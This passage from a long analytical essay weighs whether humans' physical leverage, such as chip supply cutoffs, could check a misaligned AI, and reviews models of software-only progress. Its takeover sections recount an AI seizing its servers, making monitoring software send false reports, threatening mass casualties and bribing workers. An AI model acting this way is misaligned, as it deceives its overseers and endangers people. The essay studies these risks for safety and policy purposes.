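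An AI with long-term goals would still have a strong reason to keep people alive for a while, but that doesn't mean people could use its need for them as leverage. Workers who knew what was happening could strike. An AI with weapons that could kill most of a country's population, however, might threaten to use them if anyone touched its servers. Patel suggested that governments would accept even terrible losses to avoid handing over power. Shulman was less sure, because leaders who had to choose between certain death now and a promise of good treatment might take the promise. The AI could then use the time to build machines that could work without people.

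### Power through adoption

In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that AI would come from many inventors, each adding a little, with every technology building on others. A project that kept to itself would have to make what its rivals could buy, so it would fall behind them. If he is right, a project can either trade with the rest of the economy, which can then cut it off, or avoid trade and grow slowly.

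The best-known recent version of this argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They don't mean "normal" dismissively, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting those products adopted, and they think each stage has its own speed limit. For example, electric motors did little for factories until owners rearranged their buildings and work around them. In a slide presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that slow adoption also holds back invention. He argues that AI developers have already learned most of what they can from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, which it can only do where people let it work. This can be slow, as it was for self-driving cars, which took decades.

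Narayanan also reports that in the early years of generative AI, about 40% of American adults used it, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The productivity range is exactly a quarter of the range for work hours, which amounts to assuming that people get about 25% more done in an hour of work with AI. Many people can therefore use a technology while the economy depends on it very little, though these figures are weak evidence of how long that gap will last.

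Narayanan and Kapoor also separate *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, how much it can change the world. People can build a very capable system and give it little power. They predict that control will stay mostly with people and organizations, and that a growing share of human jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

That prediction is in tension with their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a technology's social effects come from complicated interactions with people and are hard to predict from the technology alone. AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had feared did not materialize. If social effects are this hard to foresee, it is also hard to be confident that organizations will keep control when competitors gain by giving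 it up.

Critics mostly accept that adoption is often slow. *ai is not normal technology* (2026) accepts this for safety-critical fields but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A narrower reply, more relevant to physical leverage, is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, even if hospitals and banks take decades to adopt AI. The company doesn't need a regulator's approval or have to retrain customers to do this. Slow adoption elsewhere would hold it back only if its AI could not improve much without experience of the outside world.

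Slow diffusion also counts against a continuous takeoff. Christiano's view requires weaker AI to spread fast enough to double world output in four years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, and slow adoption doesn't also slow development, weaker AI might have little effect on the economy before its developers build something much stronger. People would then face the dangerous system without the experience and defenses that Christiano expects them to have.

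### People may remove the brake themselves

All three arguments could fail in the same way. People might build the automated factories that end an AI's dependence on humans, because those factories make money or because a rival is building them.

In Shulman's account, a takeover begins when an AI gains control of its own servers. Developers use software to train the AI, test it and watch it for signs of hostility, and an AI that controlled the servers could make that software report whatever it chose. Nothing physical has changed at this stage, and people could still destroy the data centers, but the false reports would keep them from knowing they had a reason to. Shulman compares the situation to a Potemkin village.

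People then build chip factories, robots and automated weapons, using AI to design and run them because they believe it is safe. Shulman thinks this could happen very quickly, perhaps in months, though that depends on disputed estimates of how fast automated industry can grow. Once the machines are in place, the takeover may consist only of their disobeying an order. Nobody would have needed to steal chips or deceive suppliers about deliveries, because governments would have approved the project.

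Patel asked whether people would agree to build a robot army. Shulman answered that distrust between countries would lead them to. A country that leads by a year or two can wait, since it could build such an army later if it had to. Once its rivals catch up, each side fears being helpless against the other, and both start building. Leaving out the weapons might not help much either, because an AI that runs all of a country's industry controls whatever that industry can make.

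*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a similar story. Researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that their best AI is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese project only months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using the AI. It designs a successor that is loyal to it, the United States and China race to build robot factories and armies, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone because it no longer needs them. In the other ending, the committee slows down and the company builds a safer system.

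A scenario helps show where leverage could fail, though it is not evidence that things would go this way. When the committee votes, it has a warning and can shut down the data centers where the machines are. Both *w* and *b* are short, and the outcome depends on whether the people in charge are willing to fall behind a competitor. After the vote, each new robot factory makes the decision harder to reverse.

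If robots did 95% of the work of making chips, the people who did the other 5% could still halt production, so humans might keep most of their leverage until the last few jobs were automated. But there would be far fewer of these workers, and an AI could more easily bribe, threaten or replace them. Each job that companies automate therefore weakens AI Impacts' objection that an AI would need the cooperation of too many workers.

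Shulman calls an AI's position "astonishingly difficult" until it controls the software, because training keeps pushing it to do well at whatever people can check, including plans for putting down an AI rebellion. He also thinks some AI systems might try to take over too early. Humans' physical leverage would be strongest then, partly because a very large model cannot hide on a home computer. In Shulman's example, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) take up 80 terabytes would need about a thousand chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each just to fit, although its developers or the AI itself might be able to make a smaller version.

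Patel asked Shulman whether AI's reliance on complex global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman thought this reliance would add some constraints if the AI revealed its intentions early, but would do little good if the AI kept them hidden while those same supply chains built everything it needed. He thinks the main protection is the chance to regulate AI through the supply chain before any of this starts. Yudkowsky and Soares want the same preventive leverage, although Shulman is much more hopeful than they are about what happens if people build the AI anyway.

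## Models of how far AI can improve without new chips

A supply cutoff leaves a project with the chips it already has, so the cutoff's effect depends on how much AI can improve on those chips alone. Economists and AI researchers have built several models to estimate this. If software on fixed hardware soon stopped improving, a cutoff would hold a dangerous project roughly where it stood. But if software could become a thousand times more efficient within a year, the project might gain a decisive advantage before the lack of new chips made much difference. To prevent that, outsiders would have to switch off the machines the project already had.

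Most of these models start at the point when AI can already do all AI research. Cutting off new chips earlier would also delay reaching that point, because human researchers would have fewer chips to work with than they had planned on.

### How progress can feed on itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the idea with a toy example. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling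 takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so that every doubling takes the same amount of time.

*Returns to research* (r) is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Let A be software efficiency and Q all the research done so far. By the definition of r, A is proportional to Q^r, which means that Q is proportional to A^(1/r). On fixed chips, the research that AI does each month is proportional to A, because more efficient software gets more thinking out of the same machines. Q therefore grows each month by a fraction proportional to A/Q, which is A^(1−1/r). A grows r times as fast as Q in percentage terms, so

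growth rate of A ∝ A^(1−1/r).

As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 (a positive exponent), slows down if r is below 1 (a negative exponent), and stays steady if r is exactly 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes one month. If r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient, take about 6.3 months. If r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 53 months.

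Even in the slow case, where r = 0.7, the first five doublings take less than ten months and make software 32 times more efficient. Developers' computing power grows much more slowly, so in the first year a developer cut off from new chips would lose much less than it would gain from better software. Eth and Davidson conclude that anyone planning a pause around the time AI automates its own research should expect about a year of progress at today's pace, even if nobody adds chips and r is below 1.

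The formula leaves out the limit on what software can get out of the chips, so at r = 1.2 it gives infinite efficiency after about nine months. In reality r has to fall toward zero as software approaches that limit, and nobody knows how far off it is. The formula also treats a smarter AI as a larger number of equal ones, and it assumes that people don't slow the work down to check it.

It also ignores the months that developers spend training each new model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay rapid growth but not prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model.

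Another omission changes the numbers more: doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate each other's work and share the chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, includes a penalty for this. Their middle estimate is that doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only about 23% faster. With that penalty, and the first doubling still taking a month, ten doublings take about 8.6 months at r = 1.2 and 15.4 months at r = 0.7, which brings the two cases much closer together. Whether r is above or below 1 still determines the long-run outcome, but over the first thousandfold gain it matters less than how fast the first doubling is.

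### How large r is

Nobody can yet observe r for AI that does all of its own research, so researchers estimate it from human work by comparing how fast the number of researchers in a field grew with how fast its software improved. For image recognition, Epoch AI's middle estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its middle estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson estimated about 1 to 4 for AI software today. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because the researchers in the historical data had more computing power every year.

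Davidson and Houlden start from the image recognition figure and adjust it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers keep improving models after the main training run | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that open up new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
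| The easiest improvements run out before 2030 | 1.2 |

The fourth and fifth rows of this table are an estimate of how a supply cutoff would affect research. Together they lower r from 4 to 1.7, so on these figures losing new chips would more than halve the returns to research but still leave them above 1.

I wouldn't rely on the final 1.2. To get from 1.4 to 2.8, Davidson and Houlden had to judge how much more useful a model becomes when its training is twice as efficient. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying r by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. They chose 2. Had they chosen 1.7 and changed nothing else, r would have been almost exactly 1. They acknowledge this, and their simulations use values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. Given that range, progress has about a 60% chance of speeding up after AI takes over the research and a 40% chance of slowing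 down.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI research takes experiments as well as thinking, and experiments use chips. A skeptic can argue that a million brilliant AIs waiting for the same few machines would get little done. The *elasticity of substitution* (σ) measures how easily more thinking can replace more computing power in AI research. When σ is near zero, more thinking can barely make up for a shortage of computing power.

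Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with a constant-elasticity formula. If L is the amount of thinking, K the computing power and Y the research output, and both inputs have equal weight, then

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Let K and L both start at 1, so that Y is 1 as well. Now hold K fixed and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks to nothing, which leaves Y at 2^(σ/(1−σ)). However many AIs join the research, and however clever they are, output never exceeds that ceiling:

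| σ | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no limit |

With any σ below 1, the acceleration eventually ends, even if r is high. Research output stops growing as it nears its ceiling, and each new idea is still harder to find than the last, so progress slows.

Researchers at Epoch AI made this objection using an estimate of about 0.7 for σ between labor and equipment in American manufacturing. They concluded that software-only growth would stop before efficiency had improved even tenfold. In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson thinks σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than nearly all the estimates for the rest of the economy.

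Part of the case is that those estimates don't apply to automated research. They come from data in which the ratio of labor to equipment varied by about a factor of two, but automated research would raise it by a factor of thousands. They mostly measure effects within about a year, but firms find ways to use plentiful labor over longer periods, and fast AIs might reorganize their work in days. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. Eight AI researchers surveyed guessed that progress would be about six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

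I think Davidson's strongest argument is that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. A skeptic may answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are useful, and that fixed chips can't run more of those. But over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, and algorithms still kept improving. This is good evidence that a shortage of large experiments hasn't strictly limited progress so far, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't limit a research force hundreds of times bigger working on the same machines.

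Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could catch bugs before running an experiment, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones, and Davidson doubts that the resulting speedup would be less than tenfold. That judgment, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, is still close to the claim in dispute, and Davidson accepts that a skeptic could simply say the ceiling is low.

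A reader objected that the formula relies on an unstated assumption about today's balance between researchers and chips. Imagine an AI company with today's chips and only one slow researcher, Bob. With both of that company's inputs set to 1, the same formula implies that billions of superintelligent researchers would make it only about four times faster. Yet real AI companies already work far more than four times faster than Bob would. A low σ also fits poorly with history. Computing power for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while research labor grew perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If σ were low, extra chips should have become almost worthless by now, but AI companies keep buying them.

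Davidson replied that companies pay heavily for both top researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is currently the sole bottleneck. But Davidson accepted that the history counts against a low σ in the simple formula. It counts for less if the second input is the number of large experiments, which hasn't grown much. The reader thought a lopsided formula might survive, in which a shortage of chips limits the gains from extra thinking but a shortage of thinking never limits the gains from extra chips. That would restore the ceiling. The objection therefore undermines the exact figures in the table more than the idea of a bottleneck, and only the bottleneck is needed for a supply cutoff to work.

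The exact value of σ matters enormously for anyone relying on a cutoff, and it will be hard to pin down. Between 0.83 and 0.91 the ceiling rises from 32-fold to about a thousandfold. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, with inconclusive results. Davidson's own forecast is cautious: a 10% to 40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. (*Effective compute* counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

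### How much progress could fit into one year

Davidson and Houlden ask how many years of ordinary AI progress a company would make in the next twelve months if it handed its research over to AI and got no more chips.

They imagine that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that it has 900 times as much thinking. They then draw values at random for four uncertain quantities and run a simulation for each combination:

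- how much faster software improves at first (2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8);
- r (0.4 to 3.6);
- the penalty for working in parallel;
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits (a factor between a million and ten thousand trillion).

About 60% of the simulations fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% fit in more than ten years' worth. In about 40%, at least three years of progress happen within four months, which would leave even less time to respond.

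A "year of progress" here means the progress AI developers have recently made in a year from new chips and better software together. That is roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute, so three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold rise. Developers took about three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so gaining three years of progress without new chips would require as much software improvement as used to take six years.

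The middle value of 8 for the first speed-up is a compromise. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed, on average, that this amount of extra thinking would make overall AI progress five times faster. If software supplies half of that progress and chips the other half, software progress alone would have to become ten times faster to achieve this. A simple formula gives 15, because thinking 30 times faster makes progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times faster, and having 30 times as many researchers makes it 30^0.3, or 2.8, times faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower number because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements. If software had been doubling in efficiency every three months, as they assume, an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days.

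The limits of software are much harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the AI would take between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They then guess how much a learner could improve on the brain, which sees relatively little data and spends much of its time on things unrelated to AI research. They admit that a lot of this is guesswork, which affects the 20% figure more than the 60% figure because ten years of progress requires software to keep improving for much longer.

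All of these results assume that σ is 1. With σ at 0.83, 900 times as much thinking would raise research output about tenfold, compared with 30-fold at σ = 1. That is still enough for the middle estimate of the first speed-up, though later improvements would add less and less. With σ at 0.5, the same increase in thinking would not quite double output, and nothing the AIs discovered afterwards could raise it past double. The 60% is therefore of little use to someone who believes in a strong bottleneck.

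Davidson and Houlden call it conservative to assume that no new chips arrive, since a real company would probably keep buying them. A supply cutoff would make the assumption true. If they are roughly right, a project cut off from new chips on the day AI took over the research would still have a better than even chance of making three years' progress within a year. Their model measures only efficiency, so it doesn't show whether three years of progress would be enough for a decisive advantage, which would also require the AI to act in the world.

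### What the 2026 papers change

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 ask what happens while people still do part of the research, which makes it possible to compare the models with AI companies as they are now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1:

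1. how fast algorithms improve relative to research effort;
2. how much better algorithms raise AI's general ability;
3. how much greater ability adds to research effort.

The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the second at 6.5, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which gives each model a single score for its ability. The third therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must add at least about 15% to research effort.

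Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score has been adding about 9% to productivity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and gave engineers no clear benefit at the time. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives roughly the same figure, while a 15% gain would have made them more than nine times as productive. The real gain per point is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

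Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow ability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from the broad ability that affects the rest of the world. AI could keep improving at work that a computer can check, such as making training cheaper, without improving nearly as much at messier tasks. That would weaken the link between software-only growth and a takeover, because an AI company's software could become much more efficient while *T*, the time until the company had a decisive advantage, hardly changed. They expect some spillover from narrow to broad ability, though, since an AI looking for cheaper training might find a way for models to learn new things from very little data.

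An appendix to the paper gives a different reason why a cutoff might work better than Forethought's figures suggest. Some algorithms are better only with large amounts of computing power. In an extreme version, AI's ability equals training compute times algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. If compute is fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises ability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it again to 1,000 does nothing. Earlier progress would then be a poor guide to progress on fixed chips, because growing compute kept raising the limit on useful efficiency. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to larger machines because larger machines kept arriving, and AIs with a fixed stock of chips might look for different algorithms.

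Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits AI's contribution to research differently. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Software-only growth needs both to rise fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that still need people limit research output. For example, if people have to do a tenth of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output can never exceed 100 times what the people could produce without AI, however fast the AI works. If only capability rises, the same amount of AI labor is spread across more tasks.

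Tadepalli estimates r separately for efficiency and capability. For efficiency it is 1.07, barely above the threshold, because AI's efficiency has been growing only slightly faster than the research workforce. For capability it is 3.45, based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has been doubling every four to five months since 2023. If long tasks are as rare in AI research as in the test suite, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every input. Tadepalli cautions that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability that software-only growth will happen.

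A firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The growth rate of efficiency also accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. If the central estimate is right, a government that wanted to prevent software-only growth would need to cut the returns on efficiency by only about 6%, which would bring them down to 1. Chip suppliers can't do this directly, since efficiency comes from better algorithms. Such a cut would be closer to the limits on algorithm research in MIRI's draft treaty.

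Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which are the main reason to expect a cutoff to work. It also leaves out AI with much better research judgment than any person, and research done without people, so it may miss the fastest scenarios too. I think the two papers together have moved the argument toward things that AI companies could measure and publish now. They also show that people can remain a bottleneck inside a company long after AI starts doing most of the work. While people are a bottleneck, a project depends on its own staff as well as its suppliers, and staff can refuse to continue.

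### From software to factories

A cutoff would also stop a slower kind of growth, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips, which are then used to develop better AI. At its largest, this loop includes the whole physical economy, with AI and robots building the mines, factories and power plants needed to make more of both. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast this could happen and divides it into three stages.

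In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones and get constant advice on what to do next, while AI plans the work of whole factories. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. More productive workers would contribute roughly a factor of two, better-run firms a factor of three, and office workers who moved to manual jobs after AI took over their old ones a factor of two.

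Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The factories together must be able to make everything they contain, but no single machine has to copy itself. Forethought thinks the number of robots could at first double in about a year, using today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. One basis for the estimate is that American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If they made only buildings and equipment, they could double what they have in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to about one.

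Another estimate of the doubling time starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does as much work as six ordinary laborers, because it works around the clock and an AI directs it well. The robot would pay for itself in about five months. But building the extra factories that fast would be enormously expensive, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Savings on human planning and design then bring it down to about a year. Both estimates are rough, as Forethought acknowledges.

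Growth then accelerates as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings would take two to six years. Ten software doublings take about 9 to 15 months in the examples above that include the penalty for working in parallel. The final stage is nanotechnology, because smaller machines are quicker to build. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks the fastest machines might double in days or weeks.

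Forethought gives several reasons industrial growth should start later than software growth. AI research happens on computers, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does, and leaves plenty of written records for AI to learn from, while data on physical work are expensive to collect. Industrial growth should also be slower at first, because a company that has trained a good AI can run millions of copies almost immediately but would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

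If this order is right, there will be a period when AI is far more intelligent than the people who made it but still depends on power plants and chip factories that people operate. The AI may be able to shorten this period, since Forethought allows that a sufficiently advanced one might skip the earlier stages and develop nanotechnology directly. On the sudden-takeover view, the AI needs only this period, or part of it, to take over. On the continuous-takeoff view, this period is people's best opportunity to use physical leverage, although by then cutting off new chips might do little to slow software progress.

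## Measurements of how much AI research depends on computing power

Modelers such as Davidson have mostly had to guess the value of σ in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate it from what AI companies have bought. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

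### Two answers from the same spending

Computing power has become dramatically cheaper compared with researchers' pay. A company that can easily use one in place of the other should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in a fixed ratio should hardly have changed its mix. σ is the size of this response. If K is research compute, H the number of staff, w their pay and p the price of one operation, then

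ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant.

When pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per employee stays the same if σ is 0, doubles if σ is 1, and rises about sixfold if σ is 2.58. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58. If that estimate is right, a project with plenty of AI researchers could keep improving its software without new chips, as long as new ideas didn't become too hard to find.

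For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of operations, dividing each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. Researchers often want to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, and those have grown enormously, so each test takes more operations than it used to. The resulting σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

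Both estimates start from the fact that pay became a smaller share of these companies' research spending. Suppose a company once spent half its research budget on people and half on compute, and now spends a fifth on people and four fifths on compute. If compute got cheaper, the company shifted its spending toward the input whose price was falling, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. But suppose the price of an operation halved while an experiment came to need ten times as many operations. Each experiment then costs five times as much. If pay rose by less than that, the company shifted its spending toward the input whose price was rising faster, which suggests that researchers can't easily replace compute. Which conclusion is right depends on whether research needs operations of any kind or experiments near the size of the best models.

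One result favors the second version. If raw operations were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the second version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant, when the second version requires data on how it changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the second version's closer fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation, against 86% for the first) is no reason to prefer it.

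The gap between the two versions appeared in every check. With DeepMind alone, which has the best pay data, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. With only the years from 2020 on, they were 1.49 and −0.77. A different way of pricing compute gave 0.89 and −0.13, which Whitfill and Wu describe as similar. But 0.89 is below 1, so under the equal-weights formula, unlimited thinking would raise research output to at most a few hundred times today's level. The margin of error includes 1, so even with the first version, this check neither establishes a cap nor lets us confidently rule one out.

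Small experiments could offer a way around the shortage of computing power. If a test on a model a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't change σ as long as the ratio of test size to full size stays fixed. It could change σ if AI systems became better than people at learning from small tests. We can't use spending records from before 2025 to check for that, because people were doing nearly all the research.

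### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described the workforce that Davidson and Houlden simulate, with 30 AI copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. Most of the five expected the main limit to be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

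They still expected AI progress to speed up, by very different amounts:

| Researcher | Ordinary progress, and the time it would take | Speed-up | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | about 3 times | more than from fixing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
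| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times at first, about 3 over the decade | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% |

The last column shows how much sooner the experimental part of a project would finish. Researchers 1 and 3 both saw experiments as a constraint, but they disagreed enormously about how much more a clever workforce could get from the same machines. One interviewee thought that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, because the results are so noisy. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI might pick more of those. Researcher 5 gave answers that don't fit together, expecting little from smaller experiments, better designs or fewer bugs, but a decade of progress in a year or two.

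These speed-ups are too high for a project under a supply cutoff, because the scenario assumed that compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate and that the AI workers had extra chips of their own. One researcher said that without more computing power, better algorithms would bring diminishing returns once the readily available advances ran out. But another pointed out that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks, takes little compute and is held back more by a shortage of talent.

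Forethought reached only five people, all through its own contacts, so their views can't be taken to represent the field. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress, which makes their agreement about the bottleneck somewhat more persuasive. They answered in March 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so they had not seen how much a model could gain from a second stage of training.

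### Strong models from modest training runs

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. According to 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argues that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability, so the compute used in a training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

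Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that people tend to overestimate the figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. A reply there notes that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest, Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

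At the chip speed implied by MIRI's draft treaty, about 13,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is less than a thousandth of the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. A leading developer could therefore stop receiving new chips and still have ample chips for its next training run. According to the post on LessWrong, this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. The draft treaty would still cover such a run because its limit is a hundred times lower, but the AI laws in California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

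Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company uses much more compute than its final training run does, because it also tests ideas and generates artificial training data. The size of the final run shows how much compute someone needs to repeat a training recipe, but a project trying to get ahead of everyone else has to find new recipes, which takes more.

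Kaplan's comparisons of loss and ability support the same conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical pretraining loss, but on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text noticeably better than either but scores 137, less than o1. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. So ability can rise a long way without better pretraining. Much of that rise came from reinforcement learning, though, which also uses chips.

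Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, and a new use of compute may have been the cause, rather than the AI research agents that many people credited. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that a LessWrong writer began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement had risen by about the same factor in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much and the company had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning a year later. The comment adds that the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did originally, as it should be if AI labor had caused a second acceleration on top of the first.

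Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

### AI workers also need chips

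OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the other input, how much research work AI can supply. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

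Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both kinds of work can help a project get more from a fixed stock of chips. An agent that watches a training run can stop it early if it goes wrong, which frees the chips for another experiment. Better code for running models lets the same chips support more AI workers. None of these rates measures σ, however, because OpenAI didn't compare how much the agents achieved with more chips and with fewer.

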